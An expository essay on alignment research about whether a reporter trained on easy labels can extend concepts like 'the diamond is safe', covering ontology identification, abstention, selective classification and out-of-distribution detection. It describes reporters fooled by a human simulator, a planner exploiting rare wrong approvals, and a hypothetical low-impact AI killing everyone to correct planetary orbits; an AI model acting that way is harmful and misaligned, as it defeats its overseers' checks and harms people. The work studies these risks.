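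Defenders have a good answer for this particular case: let the learner observe more of the world. The missing diamond changes the weight on the pedestal, the contents of the thief's bag and perhaps next month's auction in another city. The diamond's location explains why those three things are related, which the camera footage can't, so a learner that has to predict all of them needs the location. This works because a real theft leaves traces in many places. It wouldn't help decide whether the dust on the pedestal is still the owner's diamond, because the weight, chemistry and auction would be the same under either answer.

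### From diamonds to harm

The location of an intact diamond is the best counterexample to the claim that extending a concept requires value information. The diamond's location has consequences almost everywhere, and anyone who wants to steal, insure or photograph it needs the same answer about where it is. A system could plausibly extend this concept to thefts that no human had imagined while knowing nothing about what people want, at least if nobody ground up the stone.

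A species is nearly as good an example. Its members carry similar genes, so a biologist can learn a lot about all of them by examining a few. But the usual signs that animals belong to one species can conflict here too. Around California's Central Valley, neighbouring populations of *Ensatina* salamanders interbreed in a long chain, but where the ends of the chain meet in the south, the two forms rarely interbreed. Knowing exactly which populations interbreed doesn't settle whether to count them as one species or several, and a geneticist and a conservation agency might reasonably count differently.

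Values matter sooner for the concept of health. The philosopher Christopher Boorse has argued since the 1970s that health is just normal functioning for one's species, which a biologist could assess without asking what anybody wants. That account works well for a failing kidney but less well for a man who has had a vasectomy. His body no longer does something that male bodies normally do, yet he would not think the operation had made him ill. A system with only physiological information could describe his condition perfectly and still misclassify it as illness.

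Harm depends on values even in familiar cases. A surgeon and a mugger can make the same cut, and the difference lies partly in what the person being cut wanted. But people's wants are also patterns in the world with far-reaching effects, and tracking them helps a system predict human behaviour. Chan and colleagues consider the especially fortunate possibility that human values are natural abstractions that most AI systems will learn. A system might then extend "harm" well without being taught values separately, but it would still be using information about values, learned from human behaviour.

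## Can a system both never err and answer beyond its training cases?

An owner about to approve a plan that might lose her diamond gets little reassurance from a guarantee that two concepts agree on average. She wants a reporter whose "yes" she can rely on every time, including for plans that no person can follow. In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint and colleagues argue that if an automatic method could produce such a reporter from labelled easy cases, the owner could apply the method repeatedly until she had correct answers for every case. They find this so implausible that they doubt any such method exists.

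### The definitions

Flint and colleagues start with a question and a set of cases, C, in which the question has a true yes-or-no answer. The designer may reject vague questions or narrow C, for example by excluding plans that grind the diamond to dust. The easy set, E, is the part of C where people can answer the question perfectly, and they can recognise whether a case is in E. In the vault example, E might contain only the plans that use a single actuator.

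A decision boundary, B, is the set of cases in which a classifier answers "yes". Two properties of B matter:

- B is conservative if the true answer is "yes" in every case in B.
- B is helpful relative to E if B contains at least one case outside E.

Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a classifier that never answers "yes" is conservative and one that always does is helpful.

The reporter works from the predictor's program trace, a record of the intermediate values in its computation, such as the activity of every neuron in a network. A predictor does useful computation, relative to E, if some simple function of this trace gives a boundary that is both conservative and helpful. For instance, two neurons might be active together only when the diamond is in the vault.

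Flint and colleagues leave "simple" undefined because their argument doesn't depend on the definition. A strict definition will make suitable predictors hard to find, while a loose one may allow plenty of them but will make it hard to find the right function inside them. One commenter worried that a strict definition could exclude the direct translator, since translating a very sophisticated predictor's computation may take a complicated function.

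An automated ontology identifier is a method that takes a predictor that does useful computation and correctly labelled cases from E, and returns a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. Requiring the predictor to do useful computation makes the task easier, because otherwise the method might have to work on a giant lookup table, in which nothing corresponds to a diamond. Flint and colleagues hoped to prove that even this easier version is impossible.

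The definitions also apply beyond vaults. In another of the paper's examples, the predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, and the question is whether an essay is about astrology. An essay can be about astrology without containing the word, so the easy set contains only essays written in a child's vocabulary. A good translator may have to track an essay's topic. If so, a reporter could look for the topic in the trace.

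### Repeating the method

Suppose the designers start with E₀, the easy set of single-actuator plans, and B₀, the set of plans in E₀ to which people answered "yes". They apply the method and get a reporter with boundary B₁. This reporter answers "yes" to a plan that closes a door and lowers a cage at the same time. The plan is outside E₀ and too complicated for any person to judge. A conservative reporter is never wrong when it answers "yes", so the designers now have a correct label for this plan.

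The designers can then combine the two boundaries. The union B₀ ∪ B₁ is also conservative, because B₀ and B₁ contain only cases whose true answer is "yes". The designers add the new cases to the easy set to form E₁, then train another predictor and apply the method again, without any new labels from people. The next reporter has to be helpful relative to E₁, so it answers "yes" to at least one case outside E₁, which the designers also add. They keep every reporter they have found, and the group answers "yes" whenever any member does.

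Flint and colleagues then consider a fixed point, which is a boundary that another round would leave unchanged. They claim that a fixed point answers every case correctly, provided that the designers can always find a predictor that does useful computation relative to the current easy set, until that set includes all of C. They reason that a round adds nothing only if the designers can't find such a predictor. By hypothesis, that happens only when the easy set includes all of C, and the designers know the right answer to every case in the easy set.

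The claim's hypothesis needs an exception for the point where the easy set stops growing. A reporter's "no" may be wrong, so only its "yes" answers can join the training data, and a case whose true answer is "no" is in the easy set only if it was there from the start. The set therefore stops growing once it contains every case whose true answer is "yes", usually before it includes all of C. No conservative reporter can be helpful at that point. The conclusion still holds with this exception, because the group answers "yes" to every true "yes" and "no" to everything else.

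The argument depends mostly on the hypothesis that a useful predictor is always available. Flint and colleagues say they have no theory of when training on a prediction task produces useful computation. They suggest that designers could record more kinds of sensor data or change what the predictor has to predict, for example by having it predict the bottom half of each video frame from the top half. They would be surprised if cases remained unsolved and no prediction task could help with any of them.

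Flint and colleagues found no contradiction in the result, but they doubt that it could be true. The designers would begin with a finite number of answers about single-actuator plans and end up with correct answers for every plan in C, however strange. Flint and colleagues conclude that a method with a safety guarantee would generalise either not at all or very far. A method that generalised very far would extend people's concepts to new situations before people had done so themselves, and they think this requires an understanding of human values. They argue that a system would need the same understanding to stop generalising at the right point. The designers deliberately asked only factual questions, so the labels did not supply that understanding.

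In the online discussion, Flint and colleagues said that anyone who rejects this reasoning has to deny one of three things: that the question has a true answer in every case, that the method always reaches at least one new case, or that it never wrongly answers "yes". They think giving up any of these leaves little of use. Without true answers, it's unclear what a safety guarantee would guarantee. A method that never reaches a new case could just memorise its training data, and one with no safety requirement could return random answers. But the last comparison is too harsh, because a reporter that wrongly answers "yes" once in a thousand cases is imperfect but not random, and its owner might be glad to have it.

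### Progress that stops short

Every round adds at least one case, but the rounds may never cover all of C, and Flint and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the process reaches a fixed point. A commenter used the Hungarian essays to show how it could fail. Suppose the easy set contains only simple essays of at most 100,000 characters. A reporter can handle an essay of 100,001 characters if the last one is a blank space, by removing the space and classifying the rest. The next reporter can handle two extra spaces, the one after that can handle three, and so on without end. Each reporter is conservative and helpful, but together they only learn to ignore blank spaces at the end, so they will never classify a 200,000-character essay that ends in a word.

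Flint and colleagues accepted this point and suggested requiring each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases, which they called a much stronger guarantee. If every round solved 10% of what was left, less than 1% would remain after 44 rounds. But a stronger requirement also makes it less surprising that no method can meet it.

If C is finite, the process must eventually run out of new cases, though this might take a very long time. Another commenter imagined a vault with 500 actuators, each on or off. The actuators have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible settings, so if half of these are safe and each round adds one, the process takes about 2⁴⁹⁹ rounds. The commenter estimated that the universe could have performed only about 2³⁹⁹ operations since the Big Bang. Flint and colleagues replied that the process would still show that, in principle, such a method could extend a concept implausibly far.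 This reply is fair because they are asking how much a few easy labels can determine, which does not depend on how long the calculation takes.

### Reporters that are right 99% of the time

The same commenter asked what happens if the method makes occasional mistakes. With 20 on/off actuators there are 1,048,576 settings, and half of them might be safe. If each round adds one setting and one round in 1,024 makes a mistake, the expected total is about 512 mistakes. Later reporters would be trained on these false labels, which could lead to more mistakes. Flint and colleagues agreed that absolute accuracy isn't a reasonable requirement and that they would probably have to weaken it.

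Suppose a reporter needs only 99% confidence to answer "yes". One commenter argued that if the designers record the new label as only 99% certain, the next reporter gains nothing it couldn't have inferred from the original labels, and if they record it as certain, mistakes accumulate. Another commenter suggested that a system could extend a concept with less and less confidence the further it went, and thought the paradox arose only because the procedure treats a reporter's guesses as equal to the original human labels. Confidence can fall quickly when each conclusion depends on the one before. If every step has a 99% chance of being right given that the previous one was, the chance that the whole chain is right falls to about 50% after 69 steps.

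Flint and colleagues hoped to prevent this by training several reporters on the same labels and accepting a "yes" only when all of them agree. If two reporters each wrongly answer "yes" in 1% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in 0.01% of cases.

A commenter replied with an example in which the mistakes are not independent. Let each case be a number between 0 and 1, and let the true answer be "yes" up to 0.5 and "no" above it. Each reporter answers "yes" to a random half of the numbers up to 0.5, and a different random half for each reporter. But every reporter also answers "yes" to all the numbers between 0.50 and 0.51. However many reporters the designers combine, the group is still wrong about that 1% of cases. Its correct answers, meanwhile, halve with each reporter that joins:

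| Reporters that must agree | Right "yes" answers, as a share of all cases | Wrong "yes" answers, as a share of all cases | Wrong answers, as a share of all "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 1% | 95% |

In this example, requiring agreement makes a "yes" less trustworthy. An owner who hears "yes" from a single reporter can be fairly confident, but if all ten reporters answer "yes", they are almost certainly wrong. The example is artificial, since real reporters would presumably share some of their correct answers as well as their mistakes. But it shows that combining 99% guarantees does not produce a 99.9% guarantee unless something prevents the reporters from making the same mistakes.

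Flint and colleagues anticipated that reporters trained on the same data might make the same mistakes, and proposed giving them different sensors, such as a camera, a microphone and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The commenter answered that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, if only because the same laws of physics govern all of them. In practice, these sensors also couldn't distinguish a good glass copy from the diamond, because the copy looks the same on camera, has the same shape on lidar and makes no noise. And since the same people supplied all the labels, every reporter might be a human simulator, in which case a thief who could fool a person would fool them all.

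### How much do the easy labels determine?

Several commenters objected that repetition can't create evidence. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each possible rule and revises these probabilities as data come in. Once it has made full use of the labels, it can't learn anything from its own predictions, because it could already have worked them out.

Flint and colleagues agreed that no procedure can do better than a full Bayesian update, but replied that the rounds might be a way of calculating that update, much as a person solves a sudoku. The printed numbers determine the whole grid, but the solver still has to fill in one square at a time and use each square to find the next. The squares she fills in add no evidence, yet she couldn't finish without them. This is a good reply, and it means the dispute is about how much the labels determine.

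In the vault example with two features, a reporter that is guaranteed to be conservative isn't helpful. S is whether the screen shows the diamond, R is whether the diamond is in the room, and four rules fit the labels on the two easy cases: S, R, "S and R" and "S or R". To be conservative whichever rule is right, a reporter can answer "yes" only where all four rules give "yes". But "S and R" gives "no" both for (1,0), where a photograph covers the lens, and for (0,1), where a coat covers the camera, so the reporter has to answer "no" to both new cases.

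An automated ontology identifier has slightly more information, because its definition guarantees that the predictor does useful computation. This means the true answer must be "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set. That excludes "S and R", whose only "yes" is for (1,1), and leaves S, R and "S or R". But S gives "no" for (0,1), and R gives "no" for (1,0), so the identifier can't determine which new case deserves a "yes". It therefore still can't guarantee a reporter that is both conservative and helpful.

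To answer beyond the training cases, the designer has to exclude some rules in advance. Suppose she allows only R and "S or R". Both give "yes" for (0,1), so the reporter can answer "yes" when a coat covers the camera. This answer must be right if one of those two rules is the right one, but it is wrong if the right rule is S.

Now she adds (0,1) to the training data, labelled "yes", and starts the next round. Both rules gave "yes" for this case, so the new label eliminates neither, and they still disagree about (1,0) after the second round.

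The same thing happens with any number of features. Let V be the version space, the set of all allowed rules that fit the labels. A reporter that is guaranteed to be conservative can answer "yes" to a case x only if v(x) = yes for every rule v in V. If the designer adds x to the training data with that label, the new version space is

V′ = {v in V : v(x) = yes} = V.

The new label therefore doesn't change the set of cases on which all the rules agree. A learner that missed some of these cases in the first round may find them later, like the person solving the sudoku, but it can never go beyond the cases that the original labels and assumptions settled.

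Going further takes something from outside the loop, and a new sensor isn't always enough. Suppose the designers put a scale under the pedestal. There are now three features and eight possible cases. If people have still labelled only two of those cases, 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the labels, compared with four before, so the scale alone makes the right rule harder to identify. It helps if its reading lets a person add a label for a clip that used to fool her, or if the designer adds the assumption that the right rule is the one that best explains all the sensors together.

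This also suggests where the information comes from in Flint and colleagues' procedure. In each round, the designers find another predictor that does useful computation, and the method may rely on that usefulness. Suppose that in the next predictor, the only simple function that fits the labels tracks R. If the designers know that this predictor does useful computation, they know that a "yes" from R is safe. But they could hardly know this unless they already knew a good deal about which rule was right. One commenter answered the puzzle similarly, saying that the information came from assuming a true boundary and a method that could keep generalising without mistakes. Flint and colleagues replied that this is fine as long as one then doubts, as they had been arguing, that any method could satisfy the assumption.

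However, this analysis is not about values. The reporter lacks only information about which question the owner meant, so proving that no method can be both conservative and helpful would not show that methods lack information about what people want.

### Which cases are in C?

One commenter thought the meaning of C changed when Flint and colleagues brought in values. Their definitions leave out ambiguous cases, but their discussion of values depends on cases where people would need to revise the concept.

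If C excludes the diamond dust and similar cases, a perfect reporter would have to detect every possible theft and trick, but it would never have to decide what counts as the diamond. Building one from a few easy labels would be a remarkable feat of detection, but it would not obviously require any knowledge of what the owner cares about.

The hypothesis about predictors has to hold for every easy set on the way to C, so it gets stronger as C gets bigger, and it becomes much harder to believe if C includes the dust. Anyone who thinks the answer about the dust depends on what the owner wanted the diamond for should already doubt that every such case has a predictor whose trace contains the answer in a form a simple function can read off. It is therefore no paradox that this implausible hypothesis leads to an implausible conclusion.

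This is a serious objection to the part of the argument that concerns values. Flint and colleagues could answer that drawing the boundary of C, and so excluding the dust, requires knowing what people value. They hold a similar view about knowing when to stop. But they would have to defend that answer without relying on the iteration, which takes C as given.

### No impossibility proof

One commenter suggested replacing the iteration with a direct argument. Two worlds could have the same easy cases and labels, and give the reporter the same information, while the true answer to some further case is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A conservative reporter can't tell the worlds apart, so it has to answer "no" in both. The vault example works this way, with R as the right rule in one world and S in the other.

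Flint and colleagues replied that this reasoning would also show that statistical learning is impossible. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs could always have had a different distinction in mind, but in practice classifiers still learn to tell cats from dogs. They added that people learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can often see when another person has understood.

But ordinary statistical learning doesn't guarantee that every "yes" is right. A classifier that mistakes one dog in a hundred for a cat has learned a great deal, even though it isn't conservative. Flint and colleagues explain in an appendix that learning becomes hard only when it has to satisfy the safety and generalisation guarantees together. The reply does point to a real limitation, though. The two-worlds argument works only if both worlds are possible, and a justified assumption might exclude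 one. A general proof of impossibility would have to show that no such assumption is available for the concepts people care about, and counting rules can't show that.

Flint and colleagues also considered a proof based on work by David Wolpert, who proved early no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert showed that no device inside a deterministic universe can infer the opposite of its own output. Suppose we ask the reporter, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Answering "yes" is wrong because the reporter didn't answer "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it did. A conservative reporter is allowed to answer "no" wrongly, but no reporter can be right about every case if this question is one of them. Flint and colleagues thought they could probably make such an argument work, but that it wouldn't be very interesting because it would rule out the method only for questions that refer to the reporter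 itself.

They describe their write-up as early work and say they did not find a formal impossibility result. They say they argued only semi-formally that a method must either know when to stop or extend concepts without limit, and only informally that it can do neither. They add that either part could be mistaken.

They add that a proof would not rule out highly intelligent machines, or machines that talk to people in ordinary language. Researchers could still study a trained model piece by piece until they understood it and could point to the part that tracks the diamond. But they couldn't automate this work with a procedure that had only a narrow set of easy labels.

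Flint and colleagues' last example is a human mind running on a computer. This person could study a strange new theory of matter, decide what "diamond" should mean under it, and tell the vault's owner whether she still has one. They argue that if the owner trusted the answer, it would be because she and this person share values, and she would expect the person to extend the word in a way that suits her.

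## Can a system know when to stop without knowing what people value?

The vault's owner might settle for a reporter that answers questions about familiar plans and declines the rest. Alignment researchers call this abstention. Flint and colleagues considered it and rejected it, though it looks much easier than extending a concept correctly because nobody would have to trust the reporter about the diamond dust.

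They object that the system would have to recognise which cases to decline. People have most reason to revise a concept when it stops serving their goals. So the system must already know a lot about the owner's goals to tell that she would revise "diamond" if she understood a plan. Flint and colleagues add that fixing an outer limit in advance doesn't help, because the designer would still have to explain how the system knows to stop when the predictor's computation contains something that looks like an excellent match for the concept.

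This is a good argument that a system needs value information to stop in exactly the right place, but a system without it could instead stop too early. Suppose a museum guard is told to call the curator whenever anything in the gallery moves. He will call when a thief takes a painting, even if he doesn't know why anyone likes it. He will also call about the cleaner, a moth and a draught in the curtains. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many needless calls the curator will tolerate and whether the guard can see every movement that matters.

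### A dog and its mirror image

In the online discussion of the paper, Flint imagined robots operating on a pet dog and turning its whole body into a mirror image. The dog looks healthy, but it starves. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and the dog's digestion now fits the opposite form from the one in its food. An owner who didn't know this would be baffled, and even an autopsy would show normal organs.

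She could have exposed the problem by asking "will the dog be able to eat?", but she might only think to ask "is the dog healthy?" Flint would like a system to decline to answer that question. But moving a dog across the room and turning it round are simple geometric changes, just as mirroring is, and a system that declined to answer after those would be useless. He thinks a system would have to know what people value about dogs to tell that mirroring is different. Nobody would mind if the robots mirrored the diamond instead, because it would keep what people value in a diamond. A designer could add a special rule about mirroring, but Flint expects that another example of the same kind would soon turn up.

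The contrast is less clear than Flint suggests, because physics explains much of it. The arrangement of carbon atoms in a diamond is identical to its own mirror image, so mirroring changes only the stone's outer shape and the position of its flaws. A good enough predictor could also forecast, without information about anyone's wishes, that the mirrored dog will starve. A system could therefore decline to answer whenever a change affects how something will interact with its surroundings. It would then decline the question about the dog and answer the one about the diamond without any information about values.

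However, this system would decline far too often. Clipping a poodle changes how quickly it loses heat, and teaching it to sit changes its brain, but neither makes the owner wonder what "healthy" means. If the designer tells the system to ignore small changes, it may ignore one that matters. For example, many diamonds carry a tiny laser-engraved serial number, which mirroring would reverse. The physical change is tiny, but a buyer who checks the number against a certificate might refuse the stone. To treat the haircut and the serial number differently, the system has to know something about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

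### Answering "ambiguous"

One commenter replied that the owner's question doesn't need an answer in every case. The reporter could answer the easy cases and some hard but clear ones, and answer "ambiguous" to everything else. A planner that searches for plans that get a "yes" would then steer towards outcomes in which the diamond is clearly safe. The commenter compared this to making sure that nobody is burning in a volcano. The planner can bring about a situation in which the answer is clear, so people don't have to decide which arrangements of molecules count as a person. Christiano and colleagues had a similar reason for setting border cases aside.

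This reply handles the diamond dust well, since nobody has to decide what the dust is. The reporter doesn't have to distinguish "ambiguous" from "no", because the planner avoids both. But the reporter still must not answer "yes" for the mirrored dog, which seems a clear case to anyone who doesn't know that molecules can be left-handed or right-handed. The commenter accepted that there might be no way to test whether a case is ambiguous.

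The planner's search also makes rare mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the reporter wrongly answers "yes" for one plan in 100,000. An owner who thinks up a few plans will probably never encounter one of these mistakes. A planner that considers a million plans will find about ten, and it will choose one of them if it seems to need fewer resources than the plans that keep the diamond safe.

### What follows from the examples

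Another commenter suggested that every set of training examples has a closure, a larger set of cases that are definitely not too far from the examples. The closure would include anything that follows logically from the examples, and more under some fairly weak assumptions. The commenter thought it might cover most of the cases people worry about, because it is quite clear what "the diamond is there" would mean for many plans that no person can check. Flint and colleagues' procedure, which repeatedly adds new answers to the training data, would then stop at the edge of the closure, well short of covering every possible case.

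But labels alone have almost no logical consequences. If the dog in one clip is healthy, nothing follows about the dog in the next. How far the closure extends therefore depends on the assumptions, and even one that looks weak can let in the mirrored dog. For example, developers of image classifiers often add flipped copies of their training pictures with the same labels, because a dog is still a dog whichever way it faces. That assumption is sensible for photographs, but applying it to the dog's body puts the mirrored dog, which is starving, in the closure of "healthy".

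### Guarantees for a system that can refuse

Learning theorists have long studied when a system can safely decline to answer. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied programs that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They called a learning method reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A program that always answers "I don't know" passes this test, so they also required the method to be useful. The user chooses δ and ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the program must answer "I don't know" in at most a share ε of cases drawn from the same source as the training examples.

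Reliability is stricter than Flint and colleagues' standard of conservativeness, which allows a wrong "no". Usefulness is less demanding than their standard of helpfulness, because the program never has to answer a case outside the range it learned from.

Rivest and Sloan's example is a simplified version of the US tax rule about who counts as a dependant. A teacher breaks the rule into parts, such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and teaches them one at a time. For each part, the learner keeps every simple formula that fits the examples, and it classifies a new case only when the remaining formulas agree. It might output "I don't know" for a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter when all the generations in between are dead. Because it keeps a separate list of formulas for each part, it can also identify which part is causing the disagreement and ask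 the teacher for more help with it.

The teacher provides much of the guidance that would otherwise have to come from information about values, by knowing which parts make up the concept and teaching them in a sensible order. The method also assumes that each part has a correct formula on a fairly short list and that the recorded features are enough to settle the answer. If a teacher describes every dog only by its temperature, pulse and gait, the mirrored dog has the same description as a healthy one, so the learner answers "yes" instead of abstaining. This doesn't contradict Rivest and Sloan's theorem, which applies only when the recorded features are sufficient.

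*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a system that works without the teacher. It answers only where every rule in the version space agrees, so in the vault example with sixteen rules, it would refuse both unlabelled cases.

A system guaranteed to make no errors provably cannot answer a case where two of the remaining rules disagree, because either rule might be right.

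El-Yaniv and Wiener also limit how often the system has to refuse when the number of rules is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of cases it refuses is at most

(0.69 × N + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where m is the number of labelled examples and N is the number of allowed rules or the number of possible cases, whichever is smaller. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.) The vault example has four possible cases. With 100 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the system refuses at most (2.77 + 3.00)/100, or about 5.8%, of future cases.

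This seems to demand little, but it covers only future cases from the same source as the labelled ones. If the labelled clips all come from ordinary days, the system will refuse to answer whenever a photograph covers the lens, and a thief can create that case as often as she likes. The owner still never gets a wrong "yes", but if she mostly wants to know about plans unlike those in the clips, the system may refuse to answer for nearly all of them.

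When the number of rules is infinite, the system may have to refuse every new case, even if the cases come from the same source. El-Yaniv and Wiener imagine points along two curves that bulge towards each other, where the allowed rules are straight lines and the right one passes between the curves. However many points have labels, a line can still cut off the small stretch of curve between two labelled neighbours, so the remaining rules disagree about almost every new point. But they prove that when the points form a finite number of bell-shaped clusters, the share of refusals shrinks as labels accumulate.

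All of this assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the designer allowed the right rule. If she excluded it, the remaining rules can all agree on a wrong answer, as S and "S or R" did about the photograph over the lens, and nothing then triggers a refusal. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption that some allowed rule is perfect and aim to match the best allowed rule wherever the system answers. If that rule is wrong about thieves, a system that matches it will also be wrong about them whenever it answers.

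### When an adversary picks the cases

Thieves choose their methods partly because nobody has seen them before, so a guarantee that covers only cases from the same source as the training data is not enough. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds even when an adversary who knows the training data and the classifier picks the test cases freely. The system receives the whole batch of unlabeled test cases before it decides which to answer.

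The method starts with a rule that fits the training labels. It then looks for another allowed rule that gives the same answers on the training cases but different answers on many of the test cases, and it refuses to answer any test case where the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule disagrees with the original on more than a small share of the remaining test cases.

Examining cases as a batch helps because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it, and the method can detect the resulting cluster. The batch also helps when there is no adversary. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 has seen no cases of COVID-19 and may misread any single one as normal, but the method can still detect a cluster of similar unfamiliar scans.

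The guarantee depends on the complexity of the allowed rules, which Goldwasser and colleagues measure by the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way, and it is 3 for straight lines in a plane. With n labelled examples and n test cases, the share of wrong answers on the test cases is at most

ε = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, and the share of refusals on ordinary cases is at most ε too. For straight lines, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is about 9.3%. With a million examples it is about 1.1%. A second theorem shows that, for some sets of rules, no method can do much better than this.

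An owner with one diamond may not be satisfied with this, since 1.1% of a million plans is 11,000 wrong answers. There is also no useful limit on how many of the adversary's cases the system will refuse. It might refuse them all if they have nothing in common with the training cases, and no method could rule this out. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 proof by Kivinen that, even without an adversary, Rivest and Sloan's standard of perfection can require exponentially many examples to learn something as simple as a rectangle.

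Goldwasser and colleagues don't use information about values, but assume that the right rule is simple enough to be among the allowed ones and that it stays the same between training and testing. They acknowledge that the second assumption sometimes fails, for instance when a legislature changes the definition of an illegal image. It also failed when doctors revised the definition of death. One could define the right rule as the one people will eventually settle on, so that it never changes. The designer would then have to assume that this rule is among those she has allowed, which is a claim about what people will want.

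### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can't list every rule that a large neural network might have learned from its data, so they use detectors meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the most popular kinds in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Some measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from its representations of the training data. Others measure how uncertain the network's choice of label is. Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement shows whether an input is unlike the training data.

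A network learns features that help with its task, and it may ignore those that would show that an input is new. One small network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, and then received pictures of dogs. Its task had never required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it represented them similarly. Given one picture of a dog and one of a familiar class, a distance-based detector would rate the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

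Detectors based on uncertainty also missed many unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues tested them on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures, and on average it also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. A network can also be unsure about a familiar photograph if it shows several objects and the network could name any of them. The detectors distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar ones only slightly better than chance.

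The usual remedies help only in part:

- Larger networks trained on more data do better. But even for the largest one Li and colleagues tested, a classifier that had studied examples of both kinds could not fully separate the familiar pictures from a set of similar but unfamiliar ones.
- Designers can add an "anything else" category and give examples of it. In one test, the network learned "keyboard" and "porcupine", with cups and skyscrapers as the other things. It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice.
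- Designers can train a network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar pictures. This made a network better at noticing most new kinds of object, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures.
- A system can compare several models, or average over many, and treat disagreement as a warning. Li and colleagues show that this can get worse as the training data grow, because the models come to agree with one another about unfamiliar inputs as well.

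These experiments mostly used image classifiers, which don't need to represent anything beyond their categories. The predictor in the vault has to forecast everything the camera will show, so it would probably distinguish a dog from a cat even without being trained specifically to do so. Its representations should therefore give a detector more information. But the detector would still need information about which differences to look for. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar pictures, detection of that set improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the example they show, the same features made the detector worse at detecting other sets.

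### New and important are different things

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the input changes but the right label stays the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a photograph becomes grainy. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category that the network never learned. They argue that a system should usually handle covariate shifts and that only semantic shifts warrant an alarm.

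This is sensible advice for cats and aeroplanes, but someone has to decide whether the right label stays the same. Mirroring preserves the label for the diamond and arguably changes it for the dog. Sorting new cases into these two kinds requires already knowing how the concept extends to them, so a system can't use the distinction to decide when to stop.

Statistical novelty isn't a reliable guide to when a system should stop either. If the owner paints the vault bright pink, every frame of footage becomes unlike anything in the training data, but the diamond is as safe as before. If a thief replaces the diamond with a good glass copy, the footage looks ordinary. Better sensors would help detect the glass, but what counts as unusual also depends on how closely the system looks. The mirrored dog looks normal on camera but very unusual under a chemist's instruments. If the system tracked every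 atom's position, every dog would be unlike any before it, and the system would have to decline every question about dogs.

### What refusing costs

A system without value information can't tell which differences matter, so to be safe it has to refuse whenever anything it tracks is unfamiliar. Suppose it tracks 100 details of the vault, and each independently has an unfamiliar value in 1% of ordinary cases. The chance that all 100 are familiar is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the system refuses about 63% of ordinary cases. With 500 details, it refuses more than 99%. Given the information that only five of the details could matter to the owner, it would refuse about 5%.

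The numbers are invented, but they show what value information would buy. The system needs to track many details so that it doesn't miss the one that matters, and each extra detail gives it another reason to refuse. So the necessity claim looks weak for a system that only has to avoid wrong answers, and much stronger for one that also has to be of use in unfamiliar situations. (A system that refuses can also ask a person: El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, show that a good method for refusing can be turned into a good method for choosing which cases to ask about.)

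Refusing is also safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. In the vault, the diamond normally stays where it is when the reporter refuses to answer. But if the building is on fire and the only way to save the diamond is an untested combination of actuators, the owner may lose it if the reporter refuses. A driverless car that can't classify an object on the motorway can kill people by stopping suddenly as well as by driving on.

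Whether to refuse therefore depends on how much would be lost in each case. Suppose a "yes" has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong "yes" would lose a diamond worth £1,000,000, so the expected loss from answering "yes" is £20,000. The reporter should refuse if that only wastes a plan worth £5,000, but it should answer if refusing means that the diamond burns. A designer can write these losses into the system in advance, but they are information about what the owner values, and the designer may not have thought of the fire.

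A system can also refuse to classify some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of software that classifies gender from photographs of faces. Commercial versions were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the developers had trained them mainly on light-skinned faces. A system that could refuse might make fewer mistakes about dark-skinned people just by refusing to classify more of them. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method here. They say designers should collect more varied training data or, in some cases, not use machine learning at all.

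## Is a little knowledge of values enough?

Designers of systems that act, rather than only answer or refuse, often hope to restrain them with a few general concepts, such as low impact, reversibility and doing no harm. A system that could extend these concepts to new cases with little information about human values might be safe even if it misunderstood much of what people want. Armstrong argues that these concepts depend on human values more than most concepts do.

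### Orbits and extinction

In 2021, Armstrong compared two plans for building a powerful AI. In the first, researchers find out how to make an AI do any task safely, then add human values. In the second, they aim the AI at human values from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested testing the first plan by having an AI put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing a catastrophe. Armstrong prefers the second plan because he thinks no AI could pass this test without a good understanding of what people value.

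His reason is that a powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world. It may order supplies, people will react to the news that it exists, and even tiny disturbances grow over time. So its designers can only ask that its effects not be large or dangerous. But suppose the AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. The death of every human would be a trivial impact if impact were measured by the mass displaced. An AI that minimised impact by that measure might kill everybody so that it could carefully correct the orbits.

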